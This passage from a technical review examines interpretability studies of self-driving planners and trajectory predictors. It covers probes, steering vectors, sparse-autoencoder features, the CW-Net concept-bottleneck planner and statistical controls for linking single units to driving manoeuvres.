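- **Direction** is straight if the changes in heading add up to less than 15 degrees, and otherwise left or right. Stationary road users have their own class.
- **Agent type** distinguishes vehicles from pedestrians and other road users.

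These classes describe motion rather than manoeuvres, so a car that follows a gentle bend through 15 degrees in five seconds counts as going left, just like a car that turns at a junction.

Taş and Wagner then trained linear probes to predict the classes from hidden states, the vectors of 128 activations inside each network. On the Waymo data, the probe for RedMotion identified the speed class in 94.5% of cases, while always answering "low" would have been right in about 62%. Accuracy for direction was around 80%, and about half of the examples were straight.

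The high accuracy for speed is unsurprising because speed is one of the network's inputs. The RedMotion layers that Taş and Wagner probed receive only the road user's past movement, without the map or the other traffic. A probe on these layers can detect that a car has begun to turn, but it can't infer an upcoming turn from the fact that the car's lane leads only to the left.

### Control vectors

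A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test this, Taş and Wagner built control vectors, which they add to the hidden states to change the forecast. For speed, they paired examples of high and low speed and subtracted one hidden state from the other:

$$d_n = h_n^{\text{high}} - h_n^{\text{low}}$$

They reduced these differences to a single vector $v$, their first principal component. They then replaced each hidden state $h$ with

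$$h' = h + \tau v$$

and ran the rest of the network. A positive $\tau$ should make the forecast faster, and a negative one slower. They built the other vectors in the same way, from decelerating to accelerating, from left to right and from pedestrian to vehicle.

A control vector is a direction across all 128 coordinates of the hidden state, so the study did not identify individual units for speed or left turns. Its results are compatible with speed being spread over every unit in the layer.

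Taş and Wagner also used an SAE to make a second version of each vector. They encoded both hidden states in each pair, subtracted one sparse code from the other, reduced the differences to a single vector and decoded it. They used the SAE only to construct the vector, so it can't make the forecasts worse by reconstructing the activations inaccurately.

To compare the versions, they varied $\tau$ and measured how the predicted speed changed, within a range of plus or minus 50%:

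| How they made the speed vector | Pearson correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis alone | 0.988 | 0.969 |
| With an SAE of 128 features | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| With an SAE of 16 features | 0.982 | 0.770 |
| With a Koopman autoencoder (not sparse) | 0.991 | −0.057 |

The forecast speed changes almost in proportion to $\tau$, which is good evidence that the network uses this direction. The SAE adds very little. R² makes the differences look larger than they are. An R² of −0.057 alongside a correlation of 0.991 is possible only if R² measures the distance from a fixed line, probably the one on which a $\tau$ of −50 lowers the speed by 50%. Multiplying a vector by a constant would then change its R² without making it better at controlling speed.

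In one Waymo example, increasing the speed of a car that was about to turn right also changed its predicted route to another that fitted the lanes. The later layers evidently combine the altered speed with the map, so changing a momentary quantity such as speed can change the predicted manoeuvre.

Taş and Wagner also halved the speed of the recorded futures in the Waymo validation data and applied the speed vector with a $\tau$ of −50. The average error of the closest forecast fell from 3.27 to 1.17 metres. This confirms that the scale of $\tau$ is accurate, but they knew the size of the change in advance, and an engineer facing an unfamiliar style of driving would not know it.

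### Three vectors for going faster

The angles between the vectors show how strongly the network separates the four properties. Unrelated directions in a 128-dimensional space are usually close to 90 degrees apart.

| Pair of vectors | Without SAE | With SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 11.5° | 9.5° |
| Speed and agent type | 10.9° | 7.8° |
| Acceleration and agent type | 6.8° | 7.0° |
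| Speed and direction | 122.6° | 120.6° |
| Acceleration and direction | 126.8° | 122.9° |
| Agent type and direction | 128.7° | 125.8° |

The vectors for speed, acceleration and agent type are nearly the same, probably in part because almost all the high-speed examples are vehicles and nearly all pedestrians are in the low-speed class. The contrast between low and high speed is therefore also a contrast between pedestrians and vehicles. When Taş and Wagner tried other thresholds, low against moderate speed gave an equally good vector, but moderate against high speed gave one whose correlation with the predicted speed was only 0.355. The successful vector may depend largely on what separates slow road users from cars in ordinary traffic. Building the vector from vehicles alone would test this.

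Taş and Wagner expected the sparse autoencoder to produce more distinct vectors, but five of the six angles between the vectors became smaller. Their formula adds the same offset to every decoded vector, which may have reduced the angles.

The direction vector, which is more relevant to turning, works less well. Taş and Wagner measured linearity only for speed. For direction, they give one example, a car turning left in the Argoverse data. Pushing the hidden states further left made the predicted car accelerate, while pushing them strongly to the right made it stop instead of turning right. Taş and Wagner suggest that the rightward push cancelled the car's actual left turn, so the car appeared to have been stationary.

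The angles point to a simpler explanation. The cosine of 122.6 degrees is −0.54, so each step towards "right" is also about half a step towards "slow", and each step towards "left" is about half a step towards "fast". This link could come from the examples, because where traffic keeps to the right, right turns are tighter and usually slower than left turns. Matching the left and right examples for speed before subtracting them might give a vector that changes only the direction.

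### A sparse feature for left turns

Motzkus and colleagues (2025) named individual sparse features in a trajectory predictor. They trained a half-size Wayformer on four datasets together and applied an SAE to its representation of the whole scene, which includes the map, the other traffic and the car's own past.

This SAE has 49,152 features, many more than the SAEs for the planners, and at most 128 are active at a time. About 45% of the features never fired. Inserting the SAE moved the forecasts by 26 centimetres on average, which is small next to the network's usual error of 135 centimetres.

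Feature 6958 is the clearest candidate for a feature that represents a manoeuvre. The examples shown for its highest activations are all left turns. When Motzkus and colleagues manually increased its activation in randomly chosen scenes, the forecasts bent strongly to the left. They also changed much more than when the other single features were tested.

Motzkus and colleagues measured the change as the distance from the original top forecast to the nearest new one. This measure is demanding because a single new forecast close to the original keeps the distance small. But it ignores direction, so the evidence that the paths went left comes from the illustrations. They don't explain how they chose the comparison features, or report separately what happens to left turns when feature 6958 is zero.

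Feature 6958 can't be a copy of a route command, so it is better evidence than the left group in Gagvani and colleagues' planner. It could still be a copy of the car's recent change of heading. One test would be whether it fires while a car is still driving straight towards a junction where it later turns left. If it fires only after the wheels have turned, it would be detecting the turn rather than predicting it.

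Motzkus and colleagues also point to a security risk. If someone altered the network's inputs to make feature 6958 fire, the forecast would show a left turn that the car isn't making.

### Inside driving models that use language

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network trained first on images and text, then to produce actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are VLAs for driving. A 36-layer language model processes the camera images and generates a short explanation of what the car should do. A second network, the action expert, then uses the language model's internal state to turn random noise into a path over several steps. *VLADriveBench (2026)* tests the link between the two networks by replacing the written explanation and having the action expert generate a path from the new text.

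Panda and colleagues also traced how removing objects from recorded images affected each layer of Alpamayo 1. The language model's hidden states barely changed in the first 15 layers. In later layers, removing a bus changed them most, while removing a car had almost no effect. In about 17% of cases, the removal had a below-median effect at the last position before the action expert but an above-median effect on the accuracy of the path. This is less than the 25% expected if the two effects were unrelated.

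In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) changed Alpamayo-R1's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next layer. They multiplied the weights for the car in front by up to about 55 before normalisation. In 50 synthetic lane-change scenes, this moved the planned path by 17 centimetres on average, with sideways shifts of up to 140 centimetres. The path tended to move towards the other car, so more attention to a hazard doesn't necessarily make the planner avoid it.

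The effect is also small compared with the randomness of the path generator. In three scenes that Prasad and colleagues ran repeatedly, changing the random seed moved the path by 3.23 metres on average, about 30 times as far as changing the attention did. They could detect the effect only because they used the same seed with and without the attention change. Anyone who amplifies a unit in such a model would also need to keep the seed fixed.

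Only one of these Alpamayo studies goes down to single units. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, wanted to make Alpamayo 1.5 smaller and estimated how much each unit matters. They imagined a gate that multiplies the output of unit $u$ and is normally 1. If $s_{u,c}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to this gate on clip $c$, the importance of the unit is the average size of the slope over $N$ recorded clips:

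$$I_u=\frac{|s_{u,1}|+|s_{u,2}|+\dots+|s_{u,N}|}{N}$$

If the slope for one clip is 0.3, closing the gate should change the loss by roughly 0.3.

In the action expert, the top 10% of units in the feedforward layers accounted for about 98% of the total importance. Kim and colleagues then removed 93.75% of the feedforward units. This step barely changed the open-loop errors, and the closed-loop results remained competitive. That is encouraging for the search for manoeuvre units, because far fewer candidates remain to be tested.

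Kim and colleagues calculated importance from only 100 clips and didn't separate them by manoeuvre. A unit that matters only in emergency swerves would have a low average importance and might be among those removed. Calculating $I_u$ separately for clips of left turns, right turns, stops and straight driving would show which units matter mainly for one manoeuvre. None of the Alpamayo studies has linked an individual unit to a manoeuvre.

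In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested small vision-language models on images from the CARLA simulator that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way an object faced. Linear probes could read presence reliably but often couldn't read orientation, and accuracy fell quickly with distance. A planner needs to know which way a distant car is facing to judge whether it is about to pull out. The models tested answer questions rather than drive, so a planner trained on paths may represent orientation better.

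### Units for "fast" and "up" in robot arms

Research on robot arms has gone further with single units. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, labelled units by their output weights instead of by what makes them fire. A feedforward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_i$ is the fixed vector that it adds to the output. This vector has the same form as the model's final output, so the model's last layer can convert it into scores for words. If the highest scores go to words such as "fast" and "quick", the unit gets the label "fast".

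In a simulator, Häon and colleagues set groups of 10 or 20 such units in the OpenVLA model to fixed values. The arm moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. They also tested groups of units in a different model, π0-FAST, with a real arm. The "slow" and "low" groups had the expected effects, but "fast" and "high" hardly differed from no intervention. Randomly chosen units also had little effect, which supports the labels for "slow" and "low". The speed test on the real arm was open-loop, meaning that the arm carried out only the unaltered actions while the researchers recorded what the altered model would have done.

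Babu and colleagues, who later built on this method, argue that units of this kind can't compute speed, because the model receives only the current moment and measuring speed takes at least two. This objection doesn't apply to most driving planners, because they receive the car's recent motion as an input. The labelling method could therefore work better in a driving VLA, where one might look for units whose weights favour "brake", "yield" or "left". Training on paths may have removed these links between a driving model's units and words, but Häon and colleagues found that units in π0 had recognisable word patterns about as often as units in the original language model.

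### Features that match one recording

The features that Swann and colleagues amplified in robot arms were exceptions. Most of the sparse features they found matched particular training episodes, meaning single recorded demonstrations of a task. They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets, half as general and half as memorised, and trained a classifier to label the rest. It uses four numbers:

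- the share of episodes in which the feature fires
- how many separate times it switches on in those episodes
- its average peak activation
- how long it stays on, as a share of the episode

The classifier labelled about 97% of features in π0.5's language layers as memorised when the model had trained on LIBERO, a dataset with 130 tasks. The share was 89% when the model had trained on DROID, which has 1,545 tasks. More varied training data seems to produce more general features.

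These percentages probably overstate memorisation, because the classifier favours features that switch on often and in many episodes. Take an invented feature that fires once in each of 5% of episodes, with a peak activation of 0.5 and a duration of a tenth of the episode. The LIBERO classifier gives

$$-4.20+1.89(1)+1.80(0.05)+0.52(0.5)-0.36(0.1)\approx-2.0$$

which corresponds to a 12% probability of being general. A driving feature for U-turns could easily have these values and fire at every U-turn in the data, in dozens of towns. The classifier would still call it memorised because U-turns are rare.

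The opposite error is easier to make with driving data, because one drive yields many similar frames. As with Gagvani and colleagues' groups, the frames that activate a feature most strongly may all come from one junction, and a researcher may then mistake a feature that has memorised that junction for a left-turn feature. Motzkus and colleagues found such a memorising feature, number 23899, in their forecasting network, and Motzkus and Bernhard later penalised planner SAEs for memorising scenes.

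Setting a minimum number of frames does little to exclude features that fire in only a few recordings. Gagvani and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5% is about 530 frames, and a feature that fired throughout just three of their recordings would pass. It would be safer to count the separate drives or junctions where a feature fires, and to show at most one frame from each.

Amplifying a feature doesn't rule out memorisation either. When Swann and colleagues amplified memorised features, the arm sometimes moved in a particular direction and sometimes seemed to repeat a movement from training. In a planner, amplifying a feature that memorised one left turn could bend the path left at any junction. If the side road leaves at a different angle from the one in training, a general left-turn feature should produce a path that follows the new road, while a memorised one may reproduce the old curve.

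## Planners trained so that chosen units carry named concepts

Engineers can choose concepts before training a network, so they don't have to search for features afterwards and work out what each one stands for. They train one layer so that each unit responds to a labelled concept, such as "close to cyclist", and make the network base its decisions only on that layer. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes these networks, called concept bottleneck models, as making predictions through intermediate concepts that a person can ideally understand.

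### How CW-Net wraps a planner

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) takes a planner that already works and adds a layer whose units carry named concepts. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, a team from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, introduced it in the 2024 preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Nature published a later version in September 2026.

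The team started with a planner that they had trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. It doesn't receive camera images. A separate perception module gives it a description of the scene $s$, with the road users, the map and the route. It then chooses a path in four steps:

1. A generator proposes candidate paths $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_k$.
2. Encoders combine the scene and each candidate $\tau_i$ into a vector $z_i$.
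3. A reward layer turns $z_i$ into a reward, which is higher the more the path resembles human driving.
4. The planner picks the path with the highest reward.

CW-Net replaces the reward layer with a concept classifier $C$ and a new reward layer $R'$:

$$c_i=C(z_i),\qquad r'_i=R'(c_i)$$

Each number in $c_i$ corresponds to one concept, and the new reward layer receives only these numbers. A dashboard shows the values for the chosen path as percentages.

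Kenny and colleagues trained $C$ and $R'$ together and kept the generator and encoders frozen, so CW-Net has the same candidate paths as the original planner and can only rank them differently. One part of the loss compares the concept activations with scenario-type labels. The other is a cross-entropy loss that trains the new reward layer to rank the original planner's chosen path highest. The training set had 130 million example scenes, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

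Three concepts mattered in the car tests: "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". They describe situations rather than the car's actions. "Approaching stopped vehicle" comes closest to a manoeuvre because a car in that situation usually has to brake, though it could also change lanes.

### Driving as before with inaccurate concepts

The finding that CW-Net hardly affects driving comes from closed-loop simulations on the nuPlan benchmark, not from the real car. Adding the concept layer changed the planner's results by less than 1% on every measure. Most of the SAEs that Motzkus and Bernhard inserted into GTRS changed its score by more than that. CW-Net has an advantage here because it trains a new reward layer to suit its concepts, whereas an SAE has to feed the existing scoring heads.

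The concept predictions were much less accurate. On held-out data, the classifier had a mean accuracy of 54%. On average, it found 77% of a concept's instances (recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (precision). For cyclists, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.00.

### Three situations on a private track

Kenny and colleagues then put CW-Net in a Motional car on closed courses, with an experienced safety driver behind the wheel. They describe three situations in which the display contradicted the driver's first explanation.

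In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the activation of "close to another vehicle" was high, and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car away from them, the activation fell and the car set off. Moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone, which weakens the evidence that the parked cars caused the stops. The team also used a different version of CW-Net here, in which the concepts run in parallel with the decision and don't determine it, so the display can only show a correlation.

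In the second, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place, with nearly the same speed and concept activation over time, which rules out the cone as the cause. It doesn't establish that the planner mistook something for a stopped vehicle, because something else about the place, such as a feature of the map, could have caused the stop. The team could have tested the explanation directly by holding the concept's unit at its average value and checking whether the planner still chose to stop.

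The third situation involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, so the driver had good reason to trust it. But the "close to cyclist" activation stayed below 1%, and the driver gradually became more careful and switched to self-driving mode at lower speeds. An investigation later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a rule-based backup system stopped the car.

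The driver's caution was justified, and the car's behaviour alone would not have prompted it. But the cause could not be identified from the low activation. A classifier with an F1 score of 0.00 for cyclists would probably show a low value near a cyclist even if the planner responded to cyclists well. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists. Engineers could also have noticed the F1 score as a warning before anyone drove the car.

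Tomov (2026) writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account, that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist case is a counterexample. The concepts explain only how the planner ranks its candidates. They don't cover the backup system, which can overrule the planner's choice, or the generator, which produces the candidates. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth track case because the generator turned out to be the cause.

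### What the explanations did for people

The preprint's statistics come from an online study in which 120 people followed reconstructions of the three situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and another saw generic ones. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large difference. The preprint does not report how often safety drivers correctly predicted the car's behavior with and without the display.

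This shows that people believed the display. In each situation, the explanation went against the driver's belief, so a wrong explanation that did the same might have lowered agreement just as much. A better test would include situations where the driver was right and the display was misleading, which should be common at 23% precision.

The published version includes studies that come closer to testing whether people can predict the car's behaviour. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one involved 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including in surprising events. The second study used recordings of a person driving on public roads, so the planner's choices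 did not affect what happened next. Drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. None of the studies measured whether the display prevents crashes.

### Whether a unit means what its label says

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the reward layer receives only the concept activations. The connections in the main version do work this way, which is stronger evidence of a causal role than an untested SAE feature provides. They also found that "approaching stopped vehicle" predicted braking well across the track tests. But neither the connections nor the braking result shows that an activation carries only the concept in its label.

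Each scene is labelled yes or no for a concept, but the unit's activation can take any value in between. Suppose two candidate paths have activations of 0.71 and 0.69 for "approaching stopped vehicle". The dashboard would show about 70% for both. If the reward layer multiplies this activation by 50, their rewards differ by 1, which may be enough to determine which path the planner chooses. That difference could encode something unrelated to stopped vehicles, such as the path's distance from the kerb. Researchers call this leakage because information that isn't part of a unit's label affects the decision through that unit.

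Some leakage is hard to avoid in CW-Net. The labels describe the scene, so they are the same for every candidate path in it. If each unit carried only its label, all the paths would have the same activations and reward, and the planner could not choose between them. The activations must therefore also contain information about the paths. Some of this information may fit the label, since one path can pass closer to a parked car than another. But CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner even though its concepts are often wrong, which suggests that the units carry a good deal of information beyond their labels.

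This offers another explanation for the stop beside the cone. The dashboard shows the activations for the chosen path. In training scenes, cars usually slow down when there is a stopped vehicle ahead, so a path that slows down may by itself raise the activation of the "approaching stopped vehicle" unit. The unit would then reflect the plan to stop rather than a vehicle the planner wrongly detected. Checking the same unit for the rejected candidates could help tell these apart. If its activation was equally high for paths that did not stop, the unit would be more likely to represent something in the scene.

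The display also can't show a concept that nobody put on the list. If the planner slows for roadworks but has no unit for them, the information still has to pass through the existing units to affect the ranking, and a person would see a plausible but wrong label. Softmax makes this worse because it forces the percentages to add up to 100 even when none of the concepts applies.

The concepts can also depend on each other. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) criticises the usual design for treating every concept as a direct cause of the output, an assumption that is often too simple for real problems. For example, a car approaching a stopped vehicle is soon close to it, so the units for both concepts become active, but the display doesn't show that one situation led to the other.

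CW-Net's explanations may not apply to the original planner, whose reward layer read $z_i$ directly, without concepts. The frozen encoders make CW-Net a closer comparison than a separate imitator would be, but the two planners could still choose the same path for different reasons, so their agreement doesn't show how the original used $z_i$.

### Feature maps that cover different places

Lighter constraints shape a layer without labels. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner called TCP so that its feature maps respond to different parts of the image. TCP receives one front-camera image, the car's speed, a route command and a goal location. Their extra loss is

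$$\hat s^{\,l}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(m^{l}_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(m^{l}_{i'j'})}\cdot\frac{\bar f_l}{\max_c \bar f_c},\qquad L_{div}=-\sum_{i,j}\max_l \hat s^{\,l}_{ij}$$

where $m^l_{ij}$ is the activation of map $l$ at position $(i,j)$ and $\bar f_l$ is the map's average activation. The first fraction divides a total weight of 1 among the positions in a map, and the second reduces the weight of less active maps.

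For example, two equally active maps might have two positions each. If both maps concentrate on the left position, the largest weights at the two positions are 1 and 0, and the loss is −1. If both spread evenly, the largest weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the loss is again −1. If one concentrates on the left and the other on the right, the largest weights are 1 and 1, and the loss is −2. Training therefore favours maps that are concentrated and different from each other.

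In closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, the driving score, averaged over five runs, rose from 53.1 to 61.9, and the share of the route completed rose from 88% to 98%. Red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn think the original planner obeyed more stop signs only because it drove more slowly.

The evidence that the maps became easier to interpret is mixed. Across four simulated towns, the highlighted regions covered 27–33% of the area of relevant objects, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, up from 6–9%. But only 1–2% of the highlighted area fell on those objects, both before and after. If that share didn't change, the highlighted area must have grown by about the same factor as the coverage. The published values are rounded, so the exact growth is uncertain, but much of the improvement may come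 from highlighting more of the image.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated the amount of highlighting with the steering. For the branch that outputs controls directly, the correlation went from −0.223 to +0.122. The explained variance therefore fell from about 5% to 1.5%, although they report that it tripled. They also count the positive sign as an improvement, but the sign means little because it depends on whether left or right counts as positive. They didn't test individual maps, so a map that responds to one part of the image could still affect turning, braking or neither.

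### Turning a unit's activation back into a picture

*Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024) replaces the convolutional layers in front of a 19-neuron circuit policy with a variational autoencoder. The encoder compresses the camera image into 32 numbers, which the decoder uses to rebuild the image and the policy uses to steer, so a researcher can change one number and see the effect on both the rebuilt image and the steering. The training loss combines the errors in the rebuilt image and the steering with a term that keeps the 32 numbers close to a standard normal distribution.

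The program names a number by raising and lowering it by two standard deviations, decoding both versions and subtracting one picture from the other. It keeps the 10% of pixels where the difference is highest, and a segmentation network identifies what those pixels show, such as road or a vehicle. In the examples shown, some numbers affect road edges and others affect the outlines of vehicles. But because the program always keeps 10% of the pixels, even a number with almost no effect on the picture gets a name.

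For the steering, Bairouk and colleagues calculate an impact score for each number $j$:

$$I_j=\frac{|\hat y^{-}-\hat y^{0}|+|\hat y^{+}-\hat y^{0}|+|\hat y^{+}-\hat y^{-}|}{3}$$

Here $\hat y^{0}$ is the normal steering output, and $\hat y^{+}$ and $\hat y^{-}$ are the outputs after raising and lowering the number. If raising it shifts the steering 0.3 to the left and lowering it shifts the steering 0.3 to the right, the score is 0.4. The score is the same if left and right are swapped, so it doesn't show whether the number is associated with left bends or right bends.

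The impact scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 among the 10% of images with the largest steering errors, but stayed below 0.5 among the 10% with the smallest. The second of the 32 numbers varied especially widely in the high-error group. This difference could help engineers find images that the network handles badly, but it doesn't link any of the numbers to a manoeuvre.

The new design also steered less accurately. In open-loop tests on recorded drives, its error was 4.67, compared with 3.22 for the same controller with convolutional layers. Bairouk and colleagues regard the lower accuracy as a trade-off for interpretability. A likely reason for it is that the 32 numbers must also encode whatever helps rebuild the picture, including sky and buildings, which leaves less room for details relevant to steering.

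## Controls that a link between a unit and a manoeuvre must pass

CW-Net's developers named its units before training, but the units could still carry information that their labels didn't cover. Units and sparse features that researchers name after training can mislead in more ways. Most research on these errors concerns language models, robot arms and simple control tasks. The tests used in that research also apply to driving planners, although the numerical results may not.

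### Choosing the best of 512 units

A search for the unit that best matches a manoeuvre always produces a winner, even if no unit has anything to do with the manoeuvre. Suppose a layer has 512 such meaningless units, all independent of one another. A researcher records 30 junctions and correlates each unit's activation with how sharply the car turned left. With $n$ independent samples, chance correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of

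$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{29}}\approx 0.19$$

A unit unrelated to a manoeuvre has about a 1 in 400 chance of reaching a correlation of 0.5 with it. Among 512 such units, the probability that at least one reaches 0.5 is about 71%, and the highest correlation is typically 0.53.

Recording more frames at the same 30 junctions hardly helps. Ten seconds at each junction, at ten frames per second, gives 3,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of independent samples stays close to 30. With 300 junctions, the best of the 512 units would typically reach a correlation of only 0.17 by chance.

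The remedy is to choose the unit on one set of drives and test it on another. If the chosen unit has no real link to the manoeuvre, its correlation on 30 new junctions will scatter around zero and exceed 0.31 only about one time in 20. Each drive has to go entirely into one set, or the same junction can appear in both. Even a unit with a real link will usually have a lower correlation on the new drives, because chance helped raise its correlation on the first set.

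Thresholds and other settings should also be tested on cases that were not used to choose them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used one layer of a language model and texts from seven online forums to tune a method for labelling sparse features. They held out another layer and four more forums.

Among the driving studies, Li and colleagues tested their units' effects on fresh data by choosing the units from five recorded MetaDrive drives and forcing them in new ones. Neither Gagvani and colleagues nor Motzkus and Bernhard report such a test for the features they selected.

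### Untrained networks and random features

A feature can reflect the structure of the input rather than anything the network learned. To check for this, a researcher randomizes the network's weights, trains an SAE on the resulting activations and names the features as for the trained network. Any result that appears in both networks is weak evidence about what the network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared features from trained and random language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They had a second language model describe each feature in words, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature fired. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. However, features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider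 range of words, while those in random networks mostly responded to one or a few.

The scores were further apart in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure after training. They suggest that language is already sparse in a way that matches its concepts, whereas a chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Turning isn't rare in city driving either, so a random planner might be easier to tell from a trained one. But groups that merely follow the route command might appear in both, and Gagvani and colleagues did not run this control for their left and right groups.

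A researcher can also randomise part of the SAE and leave the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a language model but kept each feature's direction close to a random starting direction. One such SAE had an interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained one, and did as well or better in a test of editing facts. The constraint was loose, since a cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by 37 degrees. With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. Learning the directions therefore matters, but a feature's plausible name and measurable effect don't prove that the SAE learned much.

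Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs can recover known features. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 artificial features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, it recovered 43%, and three other types of SAE recovered only 7–9%, although all four preserved about 71% of the variation. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE could therefore rebuild a planner's activations well and still have no feature for a rare manoeuvre such as a U-turn, so failing to find one is weak evidence about whether the planner represents it.

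### Training again from a different start

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random starting values may learn different features. To compare them, a researcher matches each feature's direction in the first SAE to the most similar direction in the second. A common rule counts two features as the same if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. In 384 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is usually within about 0.1 of zero, so matches this close don't happen by chance.

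Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

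The share can be much lower. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that only 30% of features recurred in an SAE with 131,000 features. Smaller SAEs shared more of their features, which is encouraging for planner SAEs with 256 or 384. But *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to small networks that solve physics equations, reports an average cosine of only about 0.35 between matched features. Features that fail to recur can still be easy to name, so a feature with a clear name still needs to pass this test.

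Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs lie in much the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space. Each SAE training run seems to divide that region along different axes. In a planner, one run might split left turns into slow and fast ones, and another into wide and tight ones. A claim about the whole group of left-turn features could then hold after retraining even if a claim about one numbered feature did not. The two planner studies each report a single training run, so their features have not been shown to survive retraining.

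Retraining the driving network itself is a harder test, because unit 249 in one network has no special relation to unit 249 in another. Researchers have to match units by what they do. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, tried this with a robot that guides a metal loop along a curved wire. They trained its network five times, divided one layer into ten groups of units each time, and recorded how removing each group changed the robot's movements on 24 images. They then sorted the 50 groups into six clusters by these changes.

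Every cluster contained groups from at least four of the five networks, and Lillian and colleagues concluded that the same functions arise each time. But the 50 groups were split into six clusters of about eight, and eight groups picked at random would come from 4.3 of the five networks on average. The result therefore adds little support for their conclusion, as shuffling the groups between clusters would have shown.

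### Features that detect and features that act

A feature can respond reliably to a red light without having much effect on the brakes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured these two properties separately in a language model in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. An input score shows whether a feature fires on the words associated with it, and an output score shows whether amplifying it makes the model produce those words. One feature that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Another feature, which raised the probability of "hair", had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81.

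Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in the first half of the network mostly detected input, while those in the last third mostly affected output. Selecting features by output score made amplification two to three times as effective. If the same pattern held in a planner, it would make sense to look for manoeuvre features near the output and cue features near the camera.

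This explains how a feature can correlate with a manoeuvre and do nothing when a researcher amplifies it. It doesn't explain why the two results sometimes have opposite signs, as they often did in the single-camera planner. Features that fire together can cause this even in a perfectly linear planner. Suppose the path's leftward displacement is

$$y = 0.2z - u$$

where $z$ and $u$ are the activations of two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. In recorded drives, an increase of 1 in $z$ usually comes with an increase of 0.5 in $u$, so the path moves by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, to the right. Amplifying $z$ alone moves it by 0.2, to the left. Anyone naming the feature from recordings would call it a right-turn feature, although its own effect is to push the path left.

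The remedy is to measure both the clarity of each candidate's meaning and its effect, as Gagvani and colleagues did. Choosing a more interpretable SAE doesn't reliably replace these measurements. Across the 90 SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, the weak link between interpretability and successful amplification disappeared among the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions. The link also depended on sparsity, with a rank correlation of 0.54 when about 50 of roughly 16,000 features were active at a time and close to zero when about 820 (5%) were. The planner SAEs have 6% and 25% of their features active. If the link depends on the share of active features rather than their number, a feature's clear meaning may predict little about its effect in these planners.

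Jørgensen and Hansen are more optimistic. They selected features whose firing closely matched the tags that users had given to forum posts, and found that amplifying these features often produced text on the tagged subject. Driving researchers could do something similar with little hand labelling, because a program can label turns, stops and many lane changes from a recorded path and a map.

### Keeping interventions within the normal range

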